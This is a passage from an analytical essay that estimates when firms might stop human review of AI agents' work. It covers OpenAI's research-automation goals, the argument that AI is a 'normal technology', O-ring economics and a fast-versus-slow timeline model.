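OpenAI's goal includes a role for people. It aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028, which it describes as able to work "under human supervision". In September 2026 it announced that it had met its earlier goal of an automated research intern, able to carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher up to a few days. OpenAI says people still set priorities, judge which results to pursue, and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy systems.

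Meeting the intern goal on time makes the 2028 target more credible. But the agents' October results show that a system can count as an intern, and perhaps later as a researcher, well before a firm could stop checking its work.

### Why people might stay

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) also expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they argue that changes in people and organisations will determine how fast AI affects society. In an earlier essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor compared AI with electricity and the internet, which were transformative but remained under human control.

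Electricity shows how long such a change can take. American factories took roughly forty years to get most of the benefit from electric motors, partly because owners had to redesign buildings laid out around a central steam engine. A software firm that wants to drop human review may similarly have to do work that doesn't depend on better models, such as rewriting its tests, restricting what agents can access and renegotiating customer contracts.

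Kapoor and colleagues also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and on open-ended work. When they had frontier agents conduct open-ended AI research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers. Those results came out before GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, and the team plans to repeat the test as models improve.

However, they criticise people who treat existing institutions as fixed, and they want to find out which bottlenecks serve a purpose rather than defend today's review process. Their argument supports a slow transition more than a permanent role for human reviewers.

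Economists have a separate reason to expect human work to remain valuable. David Autor argued in 2015 that automating some parts of a job raises the value of the parts machines can't do. Michael Kremer's 1993 "O-ring" model, named after the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*, has a similar logic. It describes production in which one bad step can ruin the whole product.

Suppose a software change is worth $5,000 if all ten steps go right and nothing if any step goes wrong. Agents do nine of the steps, and an engineer decides what the customer needs. She gets that step right 95% of the time, whereas an agent would manage 80%. Her contribution is then

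(0.95 − 0.80) × *q*⁹ × $5,000,

where *q* is the agents' success rate at each of the other steps. If *q* is 90%, she adds about $290. If it rises to 99%, she adds about $685, although she is no better at her job than before.

However, her contribution falls to zero once agents also reach 95% at her step. Amodei acknowledged in 2025 that people become more productive while they still do some of the work, but he expected AI to take over that work too. The economic argument explains why the remaining human work could be very well paid, but not how long that work will last. High pay also gives AI companies a reason to automate it.

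### How each side answers the other

People who expect a short window can reply that competition may push slow organisations to adapt faster. A new firm has no old process to dismantle, and its established rivals may have to copy it. The company that doubled its pull requests handed most of its reviewing to software within months. Agents can also do some of the work of adapting, such as writing the missing tests.

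They answer that AI is getting better at open-ended work too, as METR found with evaluation design. Experts have also underestimated recent progress. Cotra's January forecast for coding was out of date by March, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026.

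Those who expect humans to stay in the loop for a long time can reply that these surprises mostly involve well-specified tasks. METR cautions that the acceleration may not extend to messier work. AI laboratories are also unusual software firms, because they have excellent access to models and their staff understand agents' weaknesses. Anthropic's engineers merged eight times as much code as in 2024, while firms in Chen and Stratton's study opened about 36% more pull requests after adopting agents. The measures and periods differ, but the contrast suggests that progress inside a laboratory is a poor guide to progress at an average firm.

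So far, forecasters have tended to underestimate what models could do in 2026, while Amodei predicted too early that people would have less to do. Both errors are consistent with capabilities advancing quickly and firms taking time to rely on them.

A deliberate slowdown could make either forecast wrong. In September, Amodei called for the industry to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". Lifland and colleagues want a pause followed by an international agreement, but their 2027 forecast assumes nothing like this happens.

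### A fast case and a slow case

A rough date for the end of human review comes from adding three periods: the time until agents are reliable enough, the time until they are cheap enough, and the time a firm takes to change how it works. Starting from November 2026, with a 50% horizon of 40 hours, this gives

months = *D* × log₂(*H*/40) + *c* + *a*,

where *D* is the doubling time in months, *H* is the 50% horizon agents need in hours, *c* is the cost lag and *a* is the time the firm takes to adapt.

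Suppose a firm wants to stop reviewing agents' work on tasks that would take an engineer eight hours. If an undetected failure costs $5,000, the agents must succeed 95.8% of the time. With the success curve that fits GPT-5, that requires a 50% horizon of about 370 hours, or 3.2 doublings. If a failure costs $100,000, they must succeed 99.8% of the time, which requires a 50% horizon of about 16,400 hours (more than eight years of full-time work), or 8.7 doublings.

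The last column of the table gives the delay from changing one assumption in the fast case to its slow value.

| Assumption | Fast case | Slow case | Added delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling time | 3.6 months | 7 months | 11 months |
| Required success rate | 95.8% | 99.8% | 20 months |
| Cost lag | 3 months | 25 months | 22 months |
| Time to adapt | 10 months | 60 months | 50 months |
| Review ends | December 2028 | January 2039 | |

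The four delays add up to less than the full ten-year difference because a slower doubling time matters more when agents need more doublings.

The date depends most on how long firms take to adapt, which is also the least certain number. The ten-month figure comes from the company that doubled its pull requests, which took that long to reach its target under strong pressure from management. The five-year figure is a guess for a bank with old payment software. If the bank needed only two years, adaptation would add 14 months to the fast case, less than the stricter success rate or the longer cost lag would add.

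Faster AI progress would make little difference to the fast case. If horizons doubled every 1.8 months instead of every 3.6, review would end only about six months earlier, because the firm would still spend 13 months waiting for prices to fall and reorganising. A firm that prepared could save much of that time. The wait for lower prices could also disappear, since the reanalysis of METR's data suggests that typical agent runs already cost far less than an engineer.

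The 40-hour starting point may be too high for real work. OpenAI's results on its own research tasks imply a 50% horizon of two or three hours. Starting from 2.5 hours adds four doublings, which moves the fast case from December 2028 to early 2030 and the slow case to about 2041. Both sets of dates apply only to checking finished tasks, because nobody has a doubling time for judgment about what to build.
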